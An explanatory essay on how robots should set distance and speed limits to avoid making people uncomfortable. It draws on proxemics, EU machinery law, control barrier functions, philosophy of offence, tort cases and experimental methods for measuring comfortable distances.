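# Whose Comfort Sets a Robot's Limits When People Differ

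## What comfort limits are and why robots need them

A delivery robot drives down a hospital corridor and passes two people standing by the wall, about 90 cm from each. One keeps reading a phone. The other steps back and waits until the robot has gone. The robot has touched no one, but the second person would have liked it to stay further away.

The 90 cm gap came from a comfort limit, a rule about distance, speed or force that a robot follows to avoid making people uncomfortable. Robots that share space with people need such rules because they will otherwise take whatever path is shortest or quickest. Each person in the corridor also has a comfort distance, the smallest gap at which they still feel at ease with another person or a robot. The two people's comfort distances differ, but the robot has only one limit, so whoever chose it also chose, perhaps without noticing, which person it would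 fit.

### Hall's four zones

Proxemics is the study of how people use distance and space with one another. The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the word in 1963 and, in *The Hidden Dimension*, sorted the distances between people into four zones. Intimate distance, for embracing or whispering, extends to 46 cm. Personal distance, for friends and family, extends to 122 cm. Social distance, for acquaintances, extends to about 3.7 m in Hall's scheme, but later surveys end it at 210 cm, the limit of the nearer half of Hall's zone. Public distance, for lectures and speeches, is anything beyond social distance.

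On this scale, the corridor robot passed both people at personal distance, closer than an acquaintance would usually stand to talk. Hall based the zones on observations of people with other people, and a robot is neither a friend nor an acquaintance, so the zones don't establish that the robot should have kept to social distance. Hall also meant the figures as a gauge of how distance affects communication, and expected them to vary between cultures. National averages for the preferred distance from a stranger do differ.

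Another problem with reading Hall's zones as rings around each person is that they were spaces in which people interact, as *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) points out. Another early researcher, Robert Sommer, proposed an invisible boundary around the body that intruders may not cross. Patterson and colleagues think the idea of a stable boundary is wrong. People let friends come closer than strangers, and they want more room from the same person at work than at a party. Distance is also only part of what makes someone intrusive. In a nearly empty airport lounge, a stranger who sits six feet away, directly facing a traveller, can be harder to bear than one who sits two seats to the side. A person who feels crowded may look away or turn aside instead of stepping back, so a robot that watches only for people stepping back will miss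 some of the discomfort it causes.

Comfort distance is still meaningful. Patterson and colleagues accept that people feel intruded upon and that some are more standoffish than others. But a measured comfort distance describes one person's response in a particular situation, to a particular robot doing a particular thing. A limit in centimetres leaves out the robot's speed and the direction it faces.

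### Injury, pain and discomfort

A robot's limits may guard against injury, pain or discomfort, and each requires a different limit. Injury is damage to the body, such as a cut or a broken finger. Pain can begin at forces too low to injure anyone. Engineers can use pain onset, the lowest force or pressure that a person reports as painful, to cap how hard a robot may press. Discomfort can occur without contact. The person who stepped back in the corridor was in no pain, and the robot, moving at walking pace 90 cm away, may have posed very little danger.

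Robotics research more often uses a two-part division. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024), a survey of robots that touch people, separates physical safety from psychological safety. Designers pursue physical safety by preventing unwanted contact or, where the task requires contact, by keeping the robot's forces within a safe range. Psychological safety means interaction that is comfortable and free of stress. Pain comes under physical safety, but the thresholds for pain and discomfort both depend on what a person reports, which varies from person to person.

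How safe a robot feels depends on more than its distance. Farajtabar and Charbonneau list comfort, predictability, transparency, trust and a sense of control, and cite work in which the robot's size, speed and path affected workers' mental stress. They add that designers often overlook these factors. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) covers robots meant to do many kinds of household and repair work. It points out that a robot that never creates a physical hazard can still feel unsafe, for instance because its user could not predict how it would respond to a command. It discusses legible motion as part of the remedy, meaning movement that lets an onlooker tell early what the robot is about to do. The second person in the corridor might have been at ease with the same 90 cm if the robot had swung towards the far wall well in advance.

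People may also feel comfortable beside a robot that could injure them, such as an arm strong enough to break a bone. A comfort limit therefore cannot replace a limit against injury, and a lack of complaints about a robot is poor evidence that it is harmless.

### Why discomfort counts as a safety matter

European law does not limit safety rules to bodily harm, though one could argue that it should because discomfort is a question of manners or good product design. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, sets the health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet to sell machinery in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. An amending law of July 2026 kept that date, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), but the European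 Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation by 2 August 2028.

The wording on stress comes in section 1.3.7 of Annex III, which deals with moving parts. Manufacturers already have to prevent dangerous contact. The section couples that duty with "the psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery", and requires them to adapt their precautions to two situations. One is people and machines working together. The other is coexistence in a shared space without direct collaboration, which describes the hospital corridor fairly well. (A strict reader might object that a person who merely walks past is not interacting with anything. The mention of coexistence without collaboration points towards including that person all the same.)

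The word "discomfort" appears in section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, which imposes a stronger duty. Manufacturers must eliminate "discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress" or reduce them to the minimum possible. But this duty protects only operators, whom the European Union defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, so it covers neither person in the corridor. The Regulation also defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a passer-by who finds the robot stressful has a better claim than one who simply dislikes having it near.

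Section 1.3.7 does not specify a distance, speed or level of stress. Technical standards have to supply those details. The formal request for the standards covers the ergonomics of psychological stress and mental workload, according to *Signed, sealed, delivered*, from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC. The Regulation excludes household appliances already covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, so it probably applies to the hospital robot but not to a robot vacuum cleaner.

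It is also unclear whether software that keeps people at ease will count as safety software. A British government memorandum, included in the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), treats AI that serves only convenience or efficiency as having no safety function, and so as outside the high-risk rules. A program that only keeps a robot at a comfortable distance from people could be classed either way, depending largely on whether its maker describes its purpose as preventing stress or pleasing customers.

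### How a limit enters the controller

A robot's controller is the software that turns a task into movements, many times a second. It can only respect a limit that someone has written as a quantity to calculate. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, do this for E²-CARE, a control system from Cornell University for robots that feed, bathe and groom people with limited mobility and prepare their meals. Their distance rule is

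h(x) = dist(robot, human) − d_min

Here x is the current state of the robot, the person and the objects around them, and d_min is the minimum distance. The state is safe when h(x) is zero or more, and the robot is too close when h(x) is negative. Suppose the first person in the corridor has a comfort distance of 0.6 m and the second has one of 1.2 m. At a gap of 0.9 m, h is +0.3 if d_min is the first person's distance and −0.3 if it is the second's. The formula does not determine which value of d_min to use.

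Engineers call a function like h a control barrier function, and Sinha and colleagues list it among the established tools of physical safety. It does more than raise an alarm at the line. The controller also restricts how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. Take α(h) = 2h, with distance in metres and time in seconds. A robot with 0.3 m to spare may then close in at up to 0.6 m/s, and one with 0.1 m to spare at up to 0.2 m/s. With nothing to spare it may not come any closer. It slows down on the way in, and if it starts on the safe side it stays there.

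Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee depends on the robot perceiving the scene correctly. Their expression for the change in h also counts only the movement of the robot's own joints, so a person who walks up to the robot can cross the line even if the robot has made no error. The robot can still retreat afterwards, as it did in one of their trials when a second person came to the table for food.

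The same system has hard constraints, which the robot may never break, and soft constraints, which it follows when it can but may relax for safety or to finish the task. The designers set the hard constraints in advance. When the robot cuts food with a knife, these include a human safety distance of 0.1 m. A language model generates the soft constraints from the task, the user's stated preferences and a map of the scene. When the robot feeds someone who is watching television, the soft constraints are to move slowly and stay out of the space between the person and the screen.

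At each step the controller looks for the movement u that is closest to the one the task calls for, u_cmd, by making this sum as small as possible:

‖u − u_cmd‖² + Σ sᵢ²

Every hard constraint must satisfy the barrier condition exactly. Each soft constraint may fall short by an allowance sᵢ, called a slack variable. The penalty grows with the square of this allowance, so an allowance of 0.2 is penalized four times as heavily as one of 0.1. The spoon may therefore pass in front of the television if there is no other way to the mouth, but the knife may not come within 10 cm of a person, even if that would be quicker.

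Whether the limit is hard or soft matters a good deal in the corridor. If the corridor is 2 m wide, the robot takes up 60 cm and a person by the wall takes up 50 cm, the widest possible gap is 90 cm. If 1.2 m is a hard constraint, the robot cannot pass the second person and has to wait. If it is a soft constraint, the robot passes along the far wall at 90 cm, and the second person steps back.

The 0.1 m distance in E²-CARE is best understood as a margin against collision. It is less than a quarter of the width of Hall's intimate zone, and few people would choose to have a knife that close to them. Even this margin cannot apply to every task, because a robot that feeds people has to touch them or come very near. For such tasks, the system switches to a compliant mode that gives way under force, and it makes an emergency stop if the force passes a preset threshold.

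Wu and colleagues' tests do not show that 10 cm is comfortable. Five people aged 20 to 26 took part in each scenario and rated perceived safety, appropriateness and satisfaction on seven-point scales. At a shared meal, they rated the full system well above a version without the constraints. But no one tried a different distance, and the participants were much younger than many of the people who need help with eating. In simulation, the robot met all its constraints 96.1% of the time while feeding someone who was watching television, and 65.9% of the time while bathing someone in bed. Perfect perception raised the bathing figure only to 73.5%. The measure pools hard and soft constraints, so it does not show how much of the shortfall came from the robot setting preferences aside.

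The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction. Manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine as it learns may later change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. A comfort setting may therefore change as long as it does not take the robot past a safety limit.

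Someone still has to choose d_min. One option is a cautious default, a single protective limit that applies to everyone unless there is a reason to change it. Another is personalization, which sets a separate limit for each person based on a stated choice, a profile or observed behaviour. A third is a negotiated norm, where the people affected agree on the rule in advance or during the encounter.

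## Deciding whose discomfort counts

All of these options require someone to decide first whose comfort distance the robot should respect. In the hospital corridor example, a manager bought the robot, a nurse sent it out, a porter works beside it all day, and the two people by the wall had no part in any of this. If only the manager and the nurse count, 90 cm was a good choice, because the delivery arrived on time and the robot hurt nobody.

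### The people a limit can serve

The owner pays for the robot, decides where it runs and is responsible for what it does. The user gives it tasks or receives its help. The worker shares its space as part of a job and may never give it a command. The bystander encounters the robot without having chosen to use it. One person can hold several of these roles, as when someone buys a robot for their own kitchen. The owner of a hospital robot is usually somewhere else when it passes people, so the owner's own comfort distance is not at stake. That owner wants a limit that allows quick work and leads to few complaints.

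Bystanders are easy to leave out. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 345 people in Germany and Japan, describes them as people who happen to share a space with a robot and who judge it from brief, unplanned encounters. It points out that research on attitudes to robots mostly studies users, even though some cleaning and delivery robots may mainly meet passers-by. A manufacturer that relies on customer feedback will also miss the people who step back from its robots, because they are not its customers.

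People's interests can conflict when a robot works in a nursing home. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025), the researchers held interviews and group discussions about a robot that would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room. They spoke to five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Suppose the robot is looking for a resident whose session starts in five minutes, and comes up behind another resident who is walking slowly down the hallway. The therapist would like it to overtake at once, and the home wants it to save staff time, but the resident in front has no part in the errand. Residents told Zhong and Schmiedel that they didn't mind a robot overtaking them, but they wanted it to pass on their left, adjust its speed, give a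 signal and not push them aside. These courtesies also matter for safety, because a fright could endanger a frail person. But each one takes time from the therapist, and a signal loud enough for someone hard of hearing may disturb a person resting nearby.

People in the same group also disagree. One resident was content for the robot to knock, come in and explain itself, while another said it should not enter without permission. A sample of five residents is too small to show how common either view is, but these two answers show that residents don't all share the same limit.

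Every group except the residents wanted the robot to coax a reluctant resident towards therapy before it accepted a refusal, and some relatives wanted it to show a degree of authority. A designer who consulted only carers and relatives would probably build a pushier robot than the residents would choose.

### Consent and the bystander

One argument for giving bystanders more protection is that they get nothing in return for their discomfort and have no control over the robot. A user puts up with a robot at close range because it brings the medicine or holds the spoon, and can usually tell it to stop. A worker is paid, may receive training and has an employer to complain to, though a worker's consent may not be fully voluntary if refusing to work near the robot means losing the job. Bystanders also know less about the machine. A nurse who has watched the robot pass a hundred times knows that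 it will stay on its path, but a visitor doesn't and may feel less safe at the same distance of 90 cm.

European law comes close to the opposite ranking, since the Machinery Regulation reserves its strongest duty on discomfort for operators.

There are, however, good arguments against giving bystanders special status. Nobody asks passers-by to consent to prams, mobility scooters or hospital trolleys, all of which pass within 90 cm of people. Exposure also matters, since a visitor who meets the robot once is uncomfortable for a few seconds, while the porter may meet it sixty times in a shift. And some users have little more choice than bystanders do. A person who cannot eat without a feeding robot did not choose it the way people choose a gadget, and a wide margin around everyone else in the dining room could leave that person waiting for food.

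In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Simpson (2018) worries that laws protecting people from offence may encourage them to take offence more readily, and so produce more of what the laws were supposed to prevent. By analogy, people who only ever see robots keep well clear of people may come to resent one that doesn't. The analogy is limited because Simpson distinguishes immediate aversion from the kind that a person broods over and interprets. Flinching from a machine that appears at one's elbow is mostly immediate, and a rule about distance seems unlikely to teach anyone to flinch.

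On balance, bystanders' lack of consent justifies giving them a wider gap when this inconveniences a user only slightly, such as by adding a few seconds to a delivery. It doesn't give them a veto over a service that someone else depends on. Any further judgment depends on how bad the discomfort is and whether the bystander could have avoided it.

### Feinberg's tests applied to a passing robot

The philosopher Joel Feinberg addressed an older form of this problem in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. Feinberg thought that preventing serious offence could also be a good reason. He used "offence" to cover a broad range of disliked mental states, including disgust, shock and embarrassment, and compared it to a nuisance such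 as a foul smell or a piercing noise. Simpson explains that a nuisance may do no lasting damage but still seize a person's attention and interrupt what they were doing.

That description fits a robot at one's elbow quite well. But according to *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002), Feinberg's account leaves out some bodily discomforts and states such as anxiety, and anxiety may be exactly what a close robot causes. Feinberg was also writing about crimes, and punishing someone requires far more justification than adding 30 cm to a robot's path. His tests are therefore more useful here as a list of things to weigh than as a threshold that discomfort must meet.

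Joel Feinberg measured the seriousness of an offence by its magnitude, whether people can reasonably avoid it and whether they consented to the risk. Magnitude depends on how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts and how widespread it is. He gave less weight to offence that stems from unusual sensitivity.

**Intensity.** Stepping back from a robot is a milder reaction than freezing or crying out. At the same distance, a person may react mildly or strongly depending on whether the robot approaches from the front, where they can see it, or from behind.

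**Duration.** Take the person with a comfort distance of 1.2 m, and treat both the person and the robot as points. A robot that passes in a straight line at a gap of 0.9 m is inside the 1.2 m circle for a stretch of

2 × √(1.2² − 0.9²) ≈ 1.6 m

The intrusion lasts 1.6 seconds at 1 m/s and 3.2 seconds at 0.5 m/s, so a robot that slows down to seem less threatening also prolongs it. A single pass hardly matters in terms of duration. For a receptionist whom the robot passes forty times a day, the forty separate interruptions add up to about a minute at the higher speed.

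*Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, from an earlier book by Feinberg, set a very strict test called the standard of universality. A reaction counted only if it could be expected from almost anyone picked at random from the whole nation, whatever their race, age or sex. If three people in ten dislike a robot passing them at 90 cm, their discomfort doesn't count against the robot under that standard. In the 1985 version, the extent of a reaction, meaning how widely it is shared, is one part of its magnitude, so the discomfort of those three in ten counts for something, and for more if it is intense.

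**Avoidability.** Nobody is entitled to protection from an experience they can escape without unreasonable effort. Feinberg's example of unreasonable effort was having to get off a bus to escape another passenger. A shopper can walk around a robot giving a demonstration in the middle of a mall, but a patient on the way to an appointment who meets one in a corridor 2 m wide can do little except press against the wall. How easy it is to escape also depends on the person's body. Most adults can easily step aside, but someone with a walking frame may be unable to, and a blind person may learn of the robot too late to avoid a collision. Looking away is enough to avoid an ugly poster, but it doesn't help with a moving robot that a person needs to watch.

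**Consent.** Someone who visits a robotics fair, or presses a button to call the robot over, has accepted that it will come close. A patient who passes a sign at the hospital door saying that robots are in use has consented much less, because someone who needs treatment can't go elsewhere. The porter has agreed by contract to work near the robot, but hardly at any distance the owner likes.

**Unusual sensitivity.** A person who panics at the sight of a robot 10 m away has a real complaint, but Feinberg would give it little weight in a rule for everyone because the reaction is unusual. Whether a reaction is unusual depends heavily on the comparison group. On a ward for people with dementia, being startled by a quiet robot may be normal, and an engineer who tested the robot on colleagues would wrongly treat that reaction as rare.

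Feinberg weighed all this against the reasonableness of the conduct. Brubaker, in a 1986 review of *Offense to Others*, lists the factors: how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, its value to society, the character of the place, whether less offensive alternatives exist, and whether the motive is spite. A robot has no life plans of its own, so what matters for the first factor is how important the task is to the user, and it is much more important to someone waiting to be fed than to someone waiting for a parcel. Less offensive alternatives are often easy to find. A robot carrying clean laundry can wait twenty seconds for the corridor to clear. If it is carrying blood to an operating theatre, it probably should go past at 90 cm, with a clear signal, even though one person will step back.

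### The ordinary person and the fragile person

Judges have had to decide how to treat sensitive people for much longer than engineers have, and two well-known legal rules seem to conflict.

In the English case *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), a tenant stored brown paper on the floor above a cellar where the landlord made paper boxes, which required hot, dry air. The heat rose through the floor, dried out the brown paper and lowered its value. The heat would not have damaged ordinary paper, and it did not trouble the people who worked upstairs. The Court of Appeal rejected the tenant's nuisance claim because a person with an exceptionally delicate trade cannot use that trade to restrict what a neighbour may lawfully do.

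The "eggshell skull" rule looks like the reverse. A wrongdoer must pay for the whole injury, even if the victim's fragility made it much worse than a normal person would have suffered. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal splashed a worker's lip because his employer was negligent. The burn was small, but it led to cancer in tissue that was already prone to it, and he died three years later. The employer had to pay for the death as well as the burn.

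The two rules are consistent because they apply at different stages. In *Robinson v Kilvert*, the judges looked at the effect on an ordinary occupier to decide whether anyone had done wrong. The eggshell skull rule determines how much a person who has already done wrong must pay. *McKinnon Industries v Walker* (1951), a later case, involved both stages. Fumes from a Canadian factory damaged a florist's orchids. The fumes were bad enough to be a nuisance to anyone, so the florist could recover for the delicate orchids too.

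Suppose a robot passes a visitor at a moderate speed and a distance most people accept, and the visitor has a panic attack. The owner has probably done nothing wrong. Now suppose the robot is going too fast and knocks the visitor's arm hard enough to bruise most people. If the arm breaks because the visitor has brittle bones, the owner pays for the fracture. An ordinary person is therefore a defensible reference point for discomfort, but an estimate of what a collision will cost has to include the most fragile people the robot may hit.

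"Ordinary" people include people with disabilities, too. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and used a long-handled hammer as a barrier, which was adequate for people who could see it. A blind man who was walking carefully with a stick missed it, fell and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable, reasoning that about one person in 500 was blind and that some of them would obviously be out walking alone. Most designers wouldn't think of protecting so small a minority. The case means that rarity is a poor excuse for ignoring a foreseeable risk, but it doesn't establish that a robot must suit the comfort of every such minority, because it was about physical injury and the precaution would have been cheap.

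Knowing that a particular person is sensitive can also change the answer. The American Law Institute (2015), a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of US law, drafted a rule on offensive touching based on a reasonable sense of dignity. Tapping a stranger on the shoulder in a cinema to ask them to turn off their phone does not offend that sense. The draft provides separately for people who know that the person they touch is unusually sensitive. H2O's casebook entry on *Wishnatsky v. Huey* describes a man who opened an office door during a private conversation and was pushed back out when the defendant closed it. He was uninjured, but said that as a born-again Christian he was especially sensitive to evil spirits. The North Dakota Court of Appeals ruled against him in 1998 because the push would not have offended an ordinary person. A robot's nudge might be excused in the same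 way with strangers, but it would be harder to excuse with a resident who had already told the staff that any touch was distressing.

### When the average person hides a group

*Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016) calls the "reasonable person" the most fundamental feature of negligence law and proposes tailoring the standard to individuals instead. A less drastic change is to choose the reference group more carefully, as a US federal appeals court did in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991).

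Kerry Ellison worked for the IRS in California. A colleague she barely knew pestered her, handed her an emotional note and later mailed her a long letter about his feelings for her. The trial judge dismissed her harassment claim because the conduct seemed isolated and trivial. The appeals court disagreed and held that the conduct should be judged as a reasonable woman would see it. The majority reasoned that women are much more often the victims of sexual assault, so they have cause to worry about advances that many men would think harmless, and that a standard that ignores sex tends in practice to be a male one. The court still said that employers need not accommodate the idiosyncratic concerns of a rare hypersensitive employee, but a judge would now compare a woman with other women when deciding whether she was hypersensitive.

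The same mistake is easy to make with distances. Suppose that 80 people in a building have a comfort distance of 0.7 m and 20 wheelchair users have one of 1.2 m. The average is 0.8 m. Each wheelchair user seems 40 cm too sensitive by that average, even though 1.2 m is normal for the group, and a limit of 0.8 m would let the robot come too close to all of them. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers University, makes a related criticism of judging how serious an offence is by what the majority feels.

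Group standards can harden into stereotypes. The dissenting judge in *Ellison* wanted a standard that did not depend on sex, and the US Supreme Court has since referred to a reasonable person in the position of the person making the claim. The Court's standard is probably better for a robot, because "seated, with the machine's arm at eye level" explains why someone might want more room, while "female" or "over 70" does not. It also covers a person sitting on a bench as well as a wheelchair user.

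### Discomfort that comes from prejudice

The discomfort discussed so far has had causes that deserve some respect, even when they are unusual, but some discomfort has causes that do not, such as prejudice. In *Virtual Prejudice* (2008), Ron Dotsch and Daniël Wigboldus had native Dutch participants walk up to avatars (computer-generated human figures) with White or Moroccan features in virtual reality. They measured how close the participants came and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a common sign of arousal. A separate test measured how strongly each participant associated Moroccans with negative things. Participants kept further away from the Moroccan avatars and had higher skin conductance near them. Both effects were stronger in people with stronger negative associations. The avatars could not hurt anyone, so the extra distance was not a response to danger.

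The experiment was about human figures, but it matters for robots that learn spacing from people. Engineers may record pedestrians and fit a model f that predicts the distance d a person leaves from what the camera shows, x, by making the total error as small as possible:

Σ (dᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Suppose the recorded pedestrians left an average of 1.0 m around members of the ethnic majority and 1.2 m around members of a minority. If the model can tell the two groups apart in the images, it will fit the data best by reproducing that difference, even if nobody writes a rule about ethnicity. Deleting an ethnicity label from the data would not help much, because faces, clothes and neighbourhoods carry the same information.

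The model treats 1.2 m as the distance that people in the minority want for themselves, when it is the distance that other people wanted to keep from them. The extra 20 cm is therefore not a courtesy, although it may look like one. A robot that veers away from only some people publicly shuns them. Where the pavement is too narrow for 1.2 m, the robot may also wait, turn back or deliver late. A designer can test for this by comparing the gaps that the robot leaves around different groups in the same setting. The comfort distance of the person being passed is better data than the habits of pedestrians who passed that person before.

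Residents may also complain to the robot out of prejudice. For example, while it guides a resident of Moroccan descent to therapy, another resident may want the pair to keep further away. Cohen-Almagor (2020) would give this complaint no weight. He argues in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously* that a racist may be truly upset to see a mixed couple holding hands, but that the upset has no moral force because its origin is morally deficient. Feinberg had similarly warned in an earlier book against letting groundless repugnance override innocent conduct.

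Feinberg's 1985 tests are less helpful here because they ignore why people are upset. If a reaction is intense and nearly universal, and the conduct has little value, he wrote, "prohibition seems reasonable even when the protected sensibilities are not". Simester and von Hirsch object that begging could become a crime on this view if enough people found it irritating. They would require a reason beyond dislike. Someone who hates a stranger's luminous orange tie has no complaint against the wearer, but might have one after being shut in a submarine with it for three months. By that standard, "it blocked my way" and "it came up behind me" are reasons for a robot to keep its distance, but "I don't like who it's with" is not. Oraegbunam (2020), in *A Critique of the Independence of the 'Offense Principle'*, reports another argument from a 1987 review by the legal scholar Harlon Dalton. Culture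 shapes disgust, and people tend to feel it towards what is unfamiliar, so a majority allowed to enforce its disgust can end up dominating everyone else's way of life.

Prejudice and well-founded fear can look exactly alike. A person who backs away from a security robot may dislike machines, or may have been treated roughly by the guards who used to patrol there. A woman who keeps well clear of a man on an empty platform may be prejudiced, prudent or both. The robot's sensors register a step back in every case, and skin conductance shows arousal but not its cause. Asking doesn't settle it either, because people often can't say why something bothers them and have good reason not to admit to bigotry. A designer who mistakes justified fear for prejudice leaves the frightened person unprotected, and the opposite mistake harms the people the prejudice is directed at.

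A designer can often avoid judging motives by looking at whom the extra distance would inconvenience, and how much. If it only delays the robot by three seconds, the robot can give the person room whatever the reason. If it means that the Moroccan resident has to wait, take a longer route or go without the robot, the person who wants the distance should have to give a reason that has nothing to do with who that resident is.

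## Measuring when a robot comes too close

A designer who has decided that visitors count as well as nurses still has to find out how close a robot can come before it makes them uncomfortable. Researchers use four main methods: they let a person stop an approaching robot, ask the person to mark a comfortable distance on a drawing, ask for a comfort rating after the robot has passed, or record the person's eye and body responses. Each method measures something slightly different, and a distance measured in one situation can be wrong by tens of centimetres in another.

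### Telling the robot to stop

In a stop-distance test, the robot drives towards a person, who says stop or presses a button when it is as close as they want it to come. The experimenter then measures the distance between them. This distance reflects how the person behaved with a real robot, and a designer can use it directly as d_min.

But the gap shows where the robot stopped, which is closer than where it was when the person decided to stop it. At 0.4 m/s, each half second between the decision and the stop shortens the measured gap by 20 cm. Slow reactions or weak brakes can therefore make a person seem more tolerant of closeness than they are.

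Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (published in September 2026 for a 2027 conference), in *CALM*, used this test to find out whether the position of a robot's arms changes how close people are comfortable letting it come. Forty-one people sat in a chair while a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked straight towards them from 3.5 m away, at 0.4 m/s. The robot held its hands 0, 25, 35 or 45 cm in front of its chest throughout the approach. Each person saw all four arm positions in a room 2.5 m wide and in another 5 m wide, in an order that varied from person to person. They clicked a mouse when the robot was as close as they found comfortable. The distances below are measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair.

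| Forward reach | Average stop, narrow room | Average stop, wide room | Distance covering 80% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

The last column combines the two rooms. About eight in ten people let the robot come at least as close as the distance shown, so a robot that stopped there would have been too close for the other two in ten. With 41 participants, each of these figures depends heavily on the eight or so most cautious people.

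Suppose a manufacturer tests the robot with its arms down and programs it to stop when its centre is 88 cm from a person. If the robot later holds its arms straight out, it still stops at 88 cm, but its hands are 45 cm nearer to the person, and the distance that suits 80% of people is now 147 cm. A limit measured from the robot's centre is therefore valid only for the posture tested.

Measuring from the fingertips would correct much of this error, but not all of it. On average, people stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm further away when its arms were straight out than when they were down. Since the arms reached 45 cm, people let the hands come 9 to 14 cm closer than they had let the chest. The 80% distance grew by 59 cm, which is more than the reach, so the cautious people wanted about 14 cm of extra room beyond the length of the arms. Gao and colleagues cannot tell whether people judged by the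 chest, the hands or the whole posture. The chair's centre is also a poor measure of where the person is, because a seated person's knees are well in front of it.

A robot that has to come close can change its posture instead of its distance. Gao and colleagues calculated how people would react if their robot had to get within 1.10 m of them. With its arms straight out, about 36% of people would want to stop it by then. If it halted at 1.47 m, lowered its arms and then continued, about 8% would want to stop it by 1.10 m. None of the participants saw the robot do this, and the movement of its arms a metre and a half away might itself alarm people.

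Comparing the two rooms showed a weakness of the stop button. Stopping distances did not differ detectably between them, yet 36 of the 41 people said the robot's nearness made them feel more constrained in the narrow room, and comfort ratings there were slightly lower. The button records only the point at which someone is uncomfortable enough to act, so it misses any earlier unease. It also gives people a control that nobody has in a hospital corridor.

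### Marking a distance on a drawing

Researchers can measure comfortable distance much more cheaply without a robot. They can show people a drawing of two figures, ask them to imagine being one figure, and have them mark how close the other may come. Cross-country surveys use this method because it needs only a sheet of paper and a translation.

A mark on a drawing records a preference about an imagined encounter. The person can't hear the motor or sense how fast the robot is moving or how tall it is. Small errors also grow with the scale of the drawing. If a 10 cm line stands for 2 m, a mark that is 5 mm off is 10 cm off in the corridor. A computer version has similar limits. Robophilosophy's *Interpersonal Distance Preferences in Human-Robot Interactions* describes an online experiment by Katharina Kühne and colleagues, in which 66 people judged distances to robots by either responding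 or holding back.

Wording is another source of error. People can judge the distance from themselves to another person as longer or shorter than the distance from that person to them, although the two are identical. *The Estimation of Physical Distances Between Oneself and a Social Robot*, by Lanfranchi and Lemonnier, examines whether this also happens with robots. The same person may give different answers to "How close may the robot come to you?" and "How close would you go to the robot?" A researcher can check by asking some people both questions and comparing the distances they mark.

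Drawings are useful for comparing groups of people who were all given the same drawing, but they are a weak basis for setting d_min unless someone has also tested some of those people with the actual robot.

### Rating a pass

The stop-distance test suits a robot that approaches someone, for example to hand over a cup. For a robot that only passes by, researchers usually fix the distance in advance and ask people afterwards how comfortable they were. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2021) did this in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human when Passed by a Robot*, with 41 people who stood still on marked footprints. Twenty met Pepper, a humanoid robot, and 21 met a plain transport vehicle. The robot passed in front, behind, on the left and on the right, at three distances and from both directions, for a total of 24 passes. People rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each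 pass.

Comfort rose with distance, but it also depended on which side the robot passed. Pepper's average comfort score was 5.47 when it passed in front of people and 4.19 when it passed behind them. The gap was smaller for the transport vehicle, which scored 5.36 in front and 4.87 behind. Scores for passing on the left and right were about equal.

Neggers and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings for each side:

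C = 1 + a(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

C is comfort and d is the distance in centimetres between the centres of robot and person. The number a sets how high comfort can rise, and σ sets how gradually it rises with distance. For Pepper, a was 6.15 and σ was 41.51 in front of the person, against 3.92 and 35.65 behind. At 90 cm the formula gives a comfort of 6.6 in front and 4.8 behind. Comfort in front is already 4.8 at 57 cm, so the robot would have to pass about 33 cm farther away behind the person to give the same comfort.

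More distance may not solve the problem, either. The curve for passes behind a person levels off at 4.9, so by this formula Pepper would never score a 5 there at any distance. That is an extrapolation, since nobody tested Pepper beyond 90 cm, and the curve for the front levels off slightly above 7, which the scale does not allow. Still, it fits the accounts of some participants, who could hear the robot behind them, and even feel the floor vibrate, but could not see where it was going. A signal, or a route that starts where the person can see the robot, would probably help more than another 20 cm of distance.

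The comfort zone around a person is therefore not a circle, at least when a robot is going past. Its shape also depends on the level of comfort the designer aims for. In the maps Neggers and colleagues drew from their curves, the line for a rating of 3.8 is nearly round, while the line for 5.55 stretches behind the person.

The zone seems to be reversed when a robot approaches people. *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* (2025) reports that people, whether sitting or standing, wanted more distance from a remotely operated robot when it approached from the front than from the back. The two results are compatible, because a robot coming head-on may be about to do something to the person, while one passing behind is mainly hard to keep track of. But a designer who uses the shape from one task for the other will put the extra room on the wrong side.

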